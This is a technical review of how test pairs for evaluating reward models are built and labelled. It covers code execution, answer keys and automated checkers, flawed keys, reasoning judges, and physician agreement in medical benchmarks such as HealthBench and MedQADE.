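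A separate experiment used labels from execution alone. For each contest problem in a set, Paul and colleagues sampled forty programs in each of three languages, ran them all, and checked how well each reward model placed fully correct programs in its top ten. The largest Themis-RM scored 97 to 99% and another code model, CodeScaler-8B, scored 95 to 96%, so most of Themis-RM's lead disappeared. Athene-RM-70B scored only 25 to 29%, although its rankings had matched the labels on 87.7% of the correctness pairs.

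### Why a merged commit is weaker evidence than a test run

Commits are attractive because most real code depends on other files, libraries and services, and cannot run by itself. A single file often can't even be compiled alone in languages such as Go and Rust. A benchmark limited to self-contained programs leaves out most of what programmers write.

To turn commits into pairs, Paul and colleagues first used keywords for each criterion to search for changes to a single file. Classifiers then picked out likely examples, such as changes that improve security. The researchers kept only changes that a project with several contributors had accepted after review and had not later reversed. They then required several language models to agree that each change had one clear purpose. Finally, a language model wrote an instruction that the code could plausibly answer.

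Each step can introduce errors that a test run would not. A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the change, but the maintainer may have read it quickly or missed a new bug, and nobody would have reversed the change over a bug they hadn't noticed. The classifiers and language models, not the maintainer, labelled the change as an improvement in memory use or readability, and a reward model built from a similar language model could share their mistakes.

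Another weakness is that a language model wrote the instruction after the code already existed, so the older code was never an attempt to follow it. That code may have been perfectly good for its original purpose, perhaps a smaller project or one whose users had different needs.

A label from a test run has a narrower meaning than a programmer's judgement that a commit improved readability, but anyone can check it. If someone doubts the label on a median function, they can run the function on [1, 2, 3, 4] and see whether it returns 2.5. To check the readability label, they would have to ask another programmer, who may disagree.

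### What changes when the output is visible

Running a program can also help people and language models compare responses directly. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where a user enters a programming request and gets answers from two unnamed language models. The site runs both programs and displays the results together. The user can click through a web page or play a game, edit the code, and then vote for either answer, a tie or "both bad". In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery website. Both answers look reasonable as code, but only one produces a working gallery when it runs.

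In five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run and the user had made at least two requests. These votes became BigCodeReward, a test of how well automated judges match users' choices. Each judge was a language model that can read images, and it judged the answers once from the code alone and once with the program's output, which could be text, a screenshot or a plot. It could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would match the user's vote about 33% of the time.

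| Judge | Code only | With output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen judges improved when given the output. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where the result is mainly visual. On diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. The two InternVL3 models got worse, so output helps only a judge that can interpret it. All these judges are now well behind the newest language models, which may make better use of screenshots.

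The improvement shows that the output influenced users' votes, but not that those votes were correct. A user may prefer the more attractive of two games without discovering that its scoring is broken. Zhuo and colleagues base their claim that people judge code better after running it on earlier studies in which people often misjudged correctness from the code alone. People can also run code without testing it thoroughly, as the students' errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

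The judges also saw only a screenshot of how each program looked at the start, while users could press every button. Zhuo and colleagues suggest using AI agents that operate the program before judging it.

### Qualities that tests cannot measure

A computer can measure a program's speed, but the result varies with whatever else the machine is doing. Paul and colleagues consider such measurements noisy unless the program runs in a tightly controlled, simulated environment. One of the collections they use contains 460 pairs of C++ programs, with speed labels checked in an emulator for this reason.

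Security is harder to test because it depends on what an attacker might do. Suppose a function looks up a customer by pasting the name into a database command. It works for every ordinary name, so it passes its tests, but someone who types a fragment of a command instead of a name could read the whole database. A builder can add a test for that attack only after thinking of it. Static analysers find many familiar weaknesses, but Paul and colleagues note that these tools miss weaknesses that depend on other software or on conditions while the program runs. Of the roughly 990 security pairs in their benchmark, only the eight from a collection called Vul4J have labels validated by both people and tests.

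A program's readability does not affect its output. The median function returns the same numbers if someone renames every variable in it to a random letter. Training on correctness also teaches a reward model little about readability. When Paul and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model only on correctness pairs, it scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed.

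Labels for such qualities have to come from programmers. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected developers' choices between two automatic completions, two edits to existing code and two chat answers about code. They compared these choices with those of 13 automated judges, including two reward models. The best judges matched the developers 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% on chat answers, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures overstate the agreement because they leave out pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the two responses swapped places.

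For completions, the judges gave more weight than the developers did to whether the code worked, and less to whether it was clear. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations than the developers did. A reward model could therefore do well on pairs labelled by execution and still favour code that developers would not want in their files.

Other programmers are only a partial solution. Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge a sample of 30 examples for each kind of task, and the majority agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. With so few examples, each figure could be off by 13 to 17 points. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because the developer knew the project and the team's conventions and the annotators did not.

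## Answers checked against a key

Most responses outside programming can't be run on a computer, but many questions have a short correct answer that can be stored as a key. For example, an exam might ask how many milligrams of a drug to give a 70 kg patient at a dose of 5 mg per kg. The key is 350. A program finds the final answer in each response and compares it with the key. A response ending in 350 and another ending in 3,500 then make a test pair, without a doctor having to read either.

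A key is especially useful because language models often disagree about correctness. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language models compared pairs of responses, both overall and on separate qualities. When two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer.

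### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test of reward models that they compared with the results of actual training runs. One part of PPE records people's votes between responses. The other part, on correctness, turns existing tests into pairs:

1. Take up to 500 prompts from each of five tests.
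2. Sample 32 responses to each prompt from one language model, and repeat this separately with three other models.
3. Mark every response with the original test's own checker.
4. Drop prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are right, with exceptions for tests that offer very few possible answers.
5. Draw five pairs from each remaining prompt, each with one right and one wrong response.

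Three of the five tests have answer keys: MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions with up to ten options), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). For the other two, programs run Python code against test cases or check whether a response followed its instructions. The finished dataset has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and yields about 12,800 pairs, though pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

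Many test builders make a rejected response by altering the chosen one, or by changing the prompt to force a mistake. Frick and colleagues object that the builder then decides what errors look like. They also want the test to resemble training, where a reward model scores many attempts by one language model at the same prompt. PPE therefore uses errors that the language model made in ordinary attempts to answer the prompt. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to share its style, and a reward model gains little from recognising which model wrote a response.

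Natural errors can still leave surface clues, such as length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that judged answers by length alone. It scored 48 to 50% on the three tests with answer keys, about chance, but 31% on the Python problems. Reversing its choices there would give 69%, better than all but one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges compared. The best reward model overall, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% across the five tests, with 79% on MATH and 59% on GPQA.

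### JudgeBench and current scores

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to make a smaller set of hard pairs. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, two collections of reasoning and mathematics problems, and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong response. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code.

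With this method, a model scores lower on pairs made from its own responses. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score fell much less between the two sets, from 56.6% to 53.9%, so Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general but especially hard for Claude. To compare several models fairly, a builder should take the responses from a model outside the comparison.

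The chance score on JudgeBench also depends on the type of judge. Language models that compare two responses are given each pair in both orders and get no credit if their choice changes, so choosing at random each time would score 25%. A reward model that scores each response separately gives the same ranking in either order, so random scores would be right half the time. Some of the specialised judges that Tan and colleagues tested scored below 40%, possibly in part because they often favoured whichever response came first.

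Scores have risen since 2024. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) give results in *Diffusion Reward Models* for trained reward models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Cao and colleagues tested newer language models as judges on samples of the same two benchmarks.

| Model | Type | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Reward model | 63.2% | 65.8% |
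| Qwen3.6-27B | Language model as judge | 78.6% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Language model as judge | 75.9% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Language model as judge | 63.0% | 71.4% |

Skywork's model scored highest on both tests among the reward models that Wang and colleagues list. Kimi K3 had the best PPE score among the judges, at 80.9%. The reward models and the judges were not tested under identical conditions, and Cao and colleagues used only a quarter of each benchmark. That is at most 155 of the 620 JudgeBench pairs, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of at least about 5 points either way.

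The newer judges may do well on JudgeBench largely because they can solve the questions. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions directly and found that each model's overall accuracy was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and chose the right response in 56.6% of pairs. Its two scores differed more within individual subjects. In mathematics it judged 75% of pairs correctly and solved 59% of the questions, while in code it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%.

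### When the checker misreads an answer

A response to the dose question might end in "0.35 g", which equals 350 mg. A checker that compares text would mark it wrong. If the builder then pairs it with a response ending in "350 mg", the pair contains two correct answers and tests only whether the reward model prefers milligrams to grams. Rounding and equivalent formulas cause the same problem.

Tan and colleagues found such cases while building JudgeBench. They had GPT-4o-mini extract each final answer and judge it regardless of format, and they discarded responses when it disagreed with the original checker. They read the disagreements and found they were formatting errors. The method cannot catch a response that both checkers misjudge.

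Simple rules work best on short answers, but many exams have longer ones. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined a large collection of Chinese school mathematics questions and a set of college exam questions in at least 48 subjects. Only 60.3% of the mathematics answers and 45.4% of the college answers were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check fairly easily. The high-school answers averaged 54 words because many included explanations or covered several sub-questions.

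Two unrelated benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, measure how often checkers correctly judge whether a response matches the key. One, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), draws on questions from 41 sources and responses from 22 language models. At least two people compared each response with the key, and another settled any disagreement. The main test has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares math-verify, a widely used set of rules, with gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate language model tested.

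| Type of answer | math-verify | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Mathematical expression | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| All | 67.0% | 95.9% |

Math-verify is designed for mathematics, so its low scores on multiple choice and text mainly show the effect of using it on the wrong material. Even on numbers, it misjudged one response in seven.

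As with faulty code tests, a checker's errors rarely reverse a pair. If half of all responses are right and a checker independently misjudges 4% of responses, both responses are right or both are wrong in nearly 8% of pairs, but the wrong response is marked as chosen over the right one in only about one pair in 600.

Error rates are much higher on difficult matches. Yan and colleagues also made a hard version from 1,000 responses on which five good language models had split three to two. The best checkers scored 87.9% on it and math-verify scored 76.0%. Since 709 of the responses are wrong, a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%, more than many of the language models did. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tended to accept wrong answers. A test built with such a checker would therefore include wrong responses among the chosen ones.

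The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more specialised science. It contains about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and specialists from several fields labelled the responses. Models trained as checkers were the most accurate, with a best result of 96.48% in chemistry, but they rejected too many right answers. General language models accepted more of the right answers, but their accuracy was less stable. Results also depended heavily on whether the checker saw the full response or only the extracted answer, and checkers did not generalise well across subjects. A builder therefore needs to test a checker on the subject and response format it will be used for.

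Agreement between two checkers is easier to obtain but weaker evidence. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gave nearly the same verdicts when both had the key, with kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 across subjects. The key probably makes the task much easier, but two models can still make the same mistake about which answers are equivalent.

### When the key is wrong

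If the stored answer to the dose question were wrongly listed as 35, a perfect checker would reject every correct response. The question would yield a pair only if some response also gave 35. The builder would mark that wrong response as chosen, and the rejected response might well be correct.

Dropping questions that a model always gets right can increase the share of these bad keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. The model's responses match the key only some of the time on 200 of the correctly keyed questions and 20 of the wrongly keyed ones. If the builder keeps only those 220 questions, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 9%. A stronger model might have mixed results on only 60 correctly keyed questions and 10 wrongly keyed ones, and the share would then be 14%.

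Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields, used a similar filter. Its organisers accepted questions that leading language models had failed to answer. This filter can admit questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI system that searches the scientific literature, and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. In a later review by the exam's organisers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The two figures aren't directly equivalent, since an expert can disagree with a correct key, but either rate would badly distort a set of test pairs.

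Answer keys in mathematics can be wrong too, even though a proof can settle an answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of advanced mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest group shrank from 50 problems to 43. The 42% includes errors in a problem's wording as well as in its answer, so the share of wrong keys may be lower.

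Builders can look for errors in a key by finding questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. An expert must then decide which answer is right, because language models often make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues showed in a comparison of 71 models.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another response to the dose question might wrongly use 7 kg for the patient's weight and 50 mg per kg for the dose. The mistakes cancel out, and the answer is still 350. A checker that looks at only the last line would mark this response as correct. The builder might then pair it with a response that used the right figures but slipped in the final multiplication, though many teachers would give that response more credit.

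Models more often reach the right answer by guessing when questions are multiple-choice. If a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, 27% of its right answers are guesses. With ten options, the share is 13%. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts for which fewer than 10% of responses were right, partly to remove lucky guesses supported by nonsensical reasoning. If all 32 responses to each question were independent guesses, this rule would remove about 60% of ten-option questions but only 3% of four-option ones.

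A builder could try to solve this by having a language model check the reasoning as well. CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability, works this way. The simpler measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k solutions reaches the right answer. With n sampled solutions, of which c are right, the estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula but counts a solution in c only if a language model also approves its reasoning, or chain of thought.

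Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether these approvals depend on the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers to competition and school mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four damaged copies of each, two with faulty reasoning and the right final answer, and two with a wrong final answer. Three language models judged every copy three times, and each model's majority verdict counted. The inventors of CoT-Pass@k used one of these models, R1-distill, as their judge. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

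| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer right | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but accepted more of them when the same wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning. Their verdicts seem to have depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

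Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so some of the edits may look like harmless typos. They also did not include the largest commercial models, but they cite concurrent work in which frontier models judged up to half of the solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning to be flawless.

This makes it hard to say how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3.6 withheld approval from 38% of the solutions with right answers by Qwen2.5-generation models, but from only 5% of those by the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The fall suggests that newer models reason better, but the judge missed the planted errors and may also reject sound reasoning. Measuring the true rate would require mathematicians to read the solutions. A builder who relies on a language model to approve the reasoning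 behind each chosen response should first test it the same way, by planting errors in the middle of solutions with right answers.

### Medical and legal questions that have a key

In medicine and law, answer keys come mostly from examinations. Questions with a keyed answer include how to calculate a dose, which nerve supplies a muscle, and which court hears a given appeal. MMLU-Pro includes law questions. Su and colleagues used a set of 638,000 college exam questions with answers written by specialists, and basic medicine and law are among its most frequent subjects.

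These questions were originally multiple choice. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options so that a model had to write its own answer. This makes guessing much harder but can leave a question with several good answers. "Which of the following is a symptom of anaemia?" has one right option on the exam paper, but fatigue, pallor and breathlessness are all correct once the options are gone. Qwen2.5-72B matched the key on only 22.6% of the test questions, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable ones missing from the key.

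An answer key can cover only part of the analysis of an open-ended case. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, scores case analyses on their conclusion, use of the facts, reasoning and application of statutes. If a builder turned such a case into an exam question, the key could cover the conclusion and perhaps the name of a statute. Two responses could then earn the same mark even if one explained why the client's evidence was weak and the other ignored the problem. Where competent lawyers would disagree about the outcome, the builder would have to leave the case out or choose one side as correct.

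An exam writer also decides in advance which facts matter. A real patient may not mention kidney disease, and a tenant may not know which clause of the lease applies, so a good response may be a question. The exam version of the dose problem supplies the patient's weight, so it cannot test whether a reward model prefers a response that asks for it.

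## Physicians as the source of labels

Questions from real patients rarely come with a reference answer, so test builders ask physicians to judge responses. Physicians agree much more often on some kinds of judgment than on others, and builders handle disputed cases in different ways.

### Three general practitioners

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on medical questions about images. Each of its 1,026 items has a question, two answers, and an image such as an X-ray or a microscope slide. The questions come from five public datasets. Ding and colleagues kept those that fewer than three of five small language models answered correctly, and clinicians rewrote or removed unclear ones. Twelve larger models then answered each question, and Ding and colleagues drew two of the answers at random to form the pair. Because the draw was random, some pairs probably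 contain two good answers or two bad ones.

Three general practitioners, each with four to five years of clinical experience, chose the better answer separately for accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Separate labels are useful because a single choice between two medical answers can hide a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, as *ProMedical* (2026) points out. But none of the six labels covers safety, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for it.

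A majority vote settled uncertain items. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of these, drawn at random, and found that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every label. But the written guideline told the doctors to choose one answer, and three people choosing between two options always produce a majority. How often all three agreed would be more informative. They would agree on 25% of items if they tossed coins, and on 73% if each independently erred on 10% of items. Ding and colleagues do report complete agreement for most of the six dimensions, which is surprising for items they selected as uncertain. The check also covers only about a twelfth of the test.

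Each label therefore means that at least two of three general practitioners preferred an answer. A specialist might disagree, and many of the images are ones that specialists normally read. In one item, the question is what a fluorescein angiogram, a picture of dye in the blood vessels of the retina, mainly shows. One answer is that the vessels are abnormal, while the other describes what retinal vessels do. The better answer depends on whether these vessels look abnormal, which an ophthalmologist is better placed to judge.

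This makes the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1 did best, matching the doctors' overall choice on 68.9% of pairs, and five models built for medicine scored between 51 and 58%. Ding and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' weak judgment, but wrong labels and pairs with no better answer could account for part of the shortfall. The number of pairs scored is also unclear. The paper lists 80 pairs for the heart, but several models scored exactly 52%, 54% or 68% on them, which is possible with 50 pairs but not with 80.

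### 60,896 judgments in HealthBench

HealthBench has enough physicians for researchers to study where disagreement comes from. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a language model's response to a health conversation met one of 34 shared criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one response and one criterion. They gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of roughly 0.36.

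Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. The physicians were thus about equally strict. Seven had unusual records, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion helps predict whether a response passes, but it explains only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree.

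Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment of particular cases. This overstates the noise because their statistical model has no term for the case. If every physician passes a good response and fails a bad one on the same criterion, that difference also counts towards the 81.8%. Kappa gives a rough correction, since a value of 0.36 means that two physicians' judgments of the same case share about 36% of the variance. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of this, which leaves about 20 for real differences between responses. About 62 of the 81.8 points are therefore disagreement.

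Builders can measure little in advance that predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. Disagreement differed slightly across specialties overall, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was significant. A classifier given a numerical summary of each case's full text did no better than chance. Another, using simple features such as length, scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A builder who wants to send only the difficult cases to a third physician must therefore have two physicians read every case first.

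### Borderline answers and missing context

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agree on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. They measured quality by the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half. The fitted curve for disagreement peaks towards the middle of the quality scale and falls at both ends.

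This result is partly circular because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. If two physicians split on a case, its pass rate is 50%, which makes it look borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas also measured quality without the verdict in question, and the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. The evidence is also weaker for bad responses than for good ones, since the lowest quality band combines the clearly bad with the nearly acceptable.

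They also examined why some questions cause more disagreement than others. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled part of HealthBench by the kind of uncertainty in each prompt. Uncertainty is reducible when it comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
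| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that physicians fill in missing details differently but can agree that evidence is mixed. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning age, pregnancy or kidney disease, one physician may picture a healthy adult and accept a short yes, while another thinks of kidney patients and rejects it. If the question is whether a supplement prevents colds and the evidence is mixed, both can accept a response that describes it as mixed.

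The comparison does not adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context, which probably apply most often to prompts with missing information, so the criteria could account for some of the effect. The confidence interval for irreducible uncertainty also includes an increase of up to a quarter in the odds of disagreement. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

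The data also limit the analysis. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so there was no majority when they disagreed. No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from individual physicians' inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so this inconsistency may be large. Borgohain and Mariathas also had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could have missed a benefit from matching specialists to questions.

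The results cover only the 34 shared criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases with criteria that physicians wrote for each case. More specific criteria might produce less disagreement, although in HealthBench the wording of the criteria made little difference.

### Agreement on scores, short answers and preferences

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies. Eleven physicians scored responses written by 160 clinicians and nine language models. Agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95% by task, but the definition of agreement also varied.

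| Task | What counts as agreement | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | Within 1 point on a 0–5 scale | 92% | 0.68 |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | Within 1 point on a 0–5 scale | 88% | 0.66 |
| Writing consultation notes | Within 10% of a 10-point scale | 77% | 0.83 |
| Explaining a diagnosis | Within 10% of a 19-point scale | 67% | 0.92 |
| Deciding on treatment and tests | Within 10% of the case's total | 95% | 0.90 |

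Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for scores, in which large differences count more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between raters / mean squared difference expected by chance).

The task with the lowest agreement, scoring explanations of a diagnosis, has the highest kappa. A difference of two points out of 19 counted as disagreement, but the physicians' scores were close compared with the spread between good and bad responses. On the published cases, a 4 and a 5 counted as agreement and scores averaged 88% of the maximum, so many would fall within a point of each other by chance.

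Weighted kappa is therefore the better guide for turning such scores into test pairs. Another physician would probably agree that an explanation scoring 14 out of 19 is better than one scoring 8, but could easily reverse the order of two diagnoses scoring 5 and 4. So the task with 67% agreement may well yield the more reliable pairs.

Buckley and colleagues also trained a language model, PrecepTron, to imitate the physicians' scores. On explanations of a diagnosis, using 93 scored responses from two cases raised its agreement with the physicians from 46% to 61%. Given only the scoring instructions, GPT-5 matched the physicians on 30% of those responses, Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68%. A model like PrecepTron can extend a small panel's labels to thousands of responses, but Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it also copies the panel's preferences and biases.

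PrecepTron's marks revealed a weakness in the scoring rules. When GPT-5 was given no more than the first 50 tokens of each published case, about 40 words, its list of ten possible diagnoses was still marked as including the right one in 42% of cases, and its first choice was marked right in 12%. From the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", it correctly guessed a rare inflammation of the brain. Even perfect agreement between physicians therefore doesn't prevent them from rewarding guesses if the rule they apply credits long lists.

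Philipp and colleagues asked physicians for a simpler judgment. Their benchmark, MedQADE, consists of 3,800 German flashcard questions, each missing one word or phrase. Five language models answered each question. Physicians marked every answer correct or incorrect, with a reference answer on the screen, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. Ten physicians rated a core of 200 questions. Pairs of these physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61.

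In the core, each physician matched the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of answers. The 84.1% agreement between pairs would imply 91% agreement with that majority if errors were independent and equally likely on every answer. The shortfall suggests that disputes cluster on certain answers, where extra votes help less. However, physicians could not reliably identify hard questions, as their difficulty ratings agreed only slightly better than chance.

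The best automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority 87.8% of the time, almost as often as a single physician did. It never abstained, while the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Four of the five models that judged their own answers scored them 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families did.

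Agreement is lower when physicians compare whole responses. In *MedSonor* (2026), which presents a language model that takes clinical audio recordings as input, physicians compared responses from seven models and could declare a tie. Two reviewers of the same pair gave the same verdict 59.6% of the time (confidence interval 46 to 74%). The two senior doctors agreed on only 52.9% of pairs, so seniority did not obviously help. Agreement is less likely with three possible verdicts than with two, which explains part of the gap with MedQADE.

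A different panel may also give different labels. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second group of clinicians rescored 30 cases, and their scores matched the first group's less closely than those of a panel of language models did. The models may have matched more closely just because they are more consistent, so the result does not show that they were right where the clinicians differed.

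### What to do with disputed cases

When physicians disagree on a case, the test's builder can drop it, ask another physician to decide, record a tie, or keep all the votes. The choice can change which reward model scores higher. Suppose ten physicians judge each of 1,000 pairs. They are unanimous on 700 and split six to four on the other 300. Model X ranks 95% of the clear pairs correctly and sides with the majority on half of the disputed ones. Model Y ranks 92% of the clear pairs correctly and sides with the majority on 70% of the disputed ones. Model X scores higher if the disputed pairs are dropped, but Model Y scores higher, 85.4% to 81.5%, if they are kept and labeled by majority vote.

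| Treatment of the 300 disputed pairs | Model X | Model Y | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Take the majority's choice as correct | 81.5% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Call them ties and give half a mark for each | 81.5% | 79.4% | 85% |
| Give credit equal to the share of physicians who agree | 81.5% | 80.6% | 88% |

Dropping disputed cases removes hard material, as does keeping only pairs whose two labels match. In the part of HealthBench with uncertainty labels, dropping disputed cases would remove 28% of cases with missing or ambiguous information and 13% of the rest. The test would then contain fewer of the vague questions that patients often ask.

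Agreement within one panel is also weak evidence about other specialties. *CLR-voyance* (2026) tested preference models only on pairs where clinicians reached a decisive verdict. On spine cases, the clinicians favoured the study's own model in 85.6% of these verdicts. All but one of the off-the-shelf preference models scored below 15% on those pairs, about what they would get by always rejecting that model's response. On obesity cases, every preference model scored between 72 and 80%.

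Asking another physician to decide keeps more of the material. In MedQADE, the first two physicians did not reach a majority on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers outside the core, and a tenth physician settled 91.6% of these. Only 2% of all answers still had no majority, and Philipp and colleagues excluded them from the analyses that needed one. However, this gave one person the deciding vote on about one label in seven, so that physician's misconceptions could affect many labels. Readers also can't tell whether a label was unanimous or decided two to one unless the builder publishes the votes.

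A third physician's vote is least useful when the first two disagree because the prompt lacks information, since the third has to guess the missing fact too. The builder could instead add the fact, for example that the person asking about ibuprofen has kidney disease, and have physicians judge the pair again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest asking physicians to flag where context is missing, which would show the builder what to add. But once the prompt includes the kidney disease, the builder can no longer use the pair to test whether a reward model prefers a response that asks about it.

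A tie is appropriate when physicians say that two responses are equally good. It is misleading when half of them strongly prefer one and half the other, since that may be a real dispute about safety. Reward models that output numbers almost never give two responses identical scores, so the builder has to decide how close the scores must be to count as a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a predicted preference between 40% and 60% corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.41 points. That threshold is meaningful only if the model's scores predict preferences accurately.

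Keeping the votes preserves the most information. As Borgohain and Mariathas note, it lets evaluators distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. It can also penalise unjustified confidence. If six of ten physicians prefer response A, pairwise accuracy gives full credit both to a reward model that predicts a 60% preference for A and to one that predicts 95%, but their average Bradley–Terry losses are 0.67 and 1.23.

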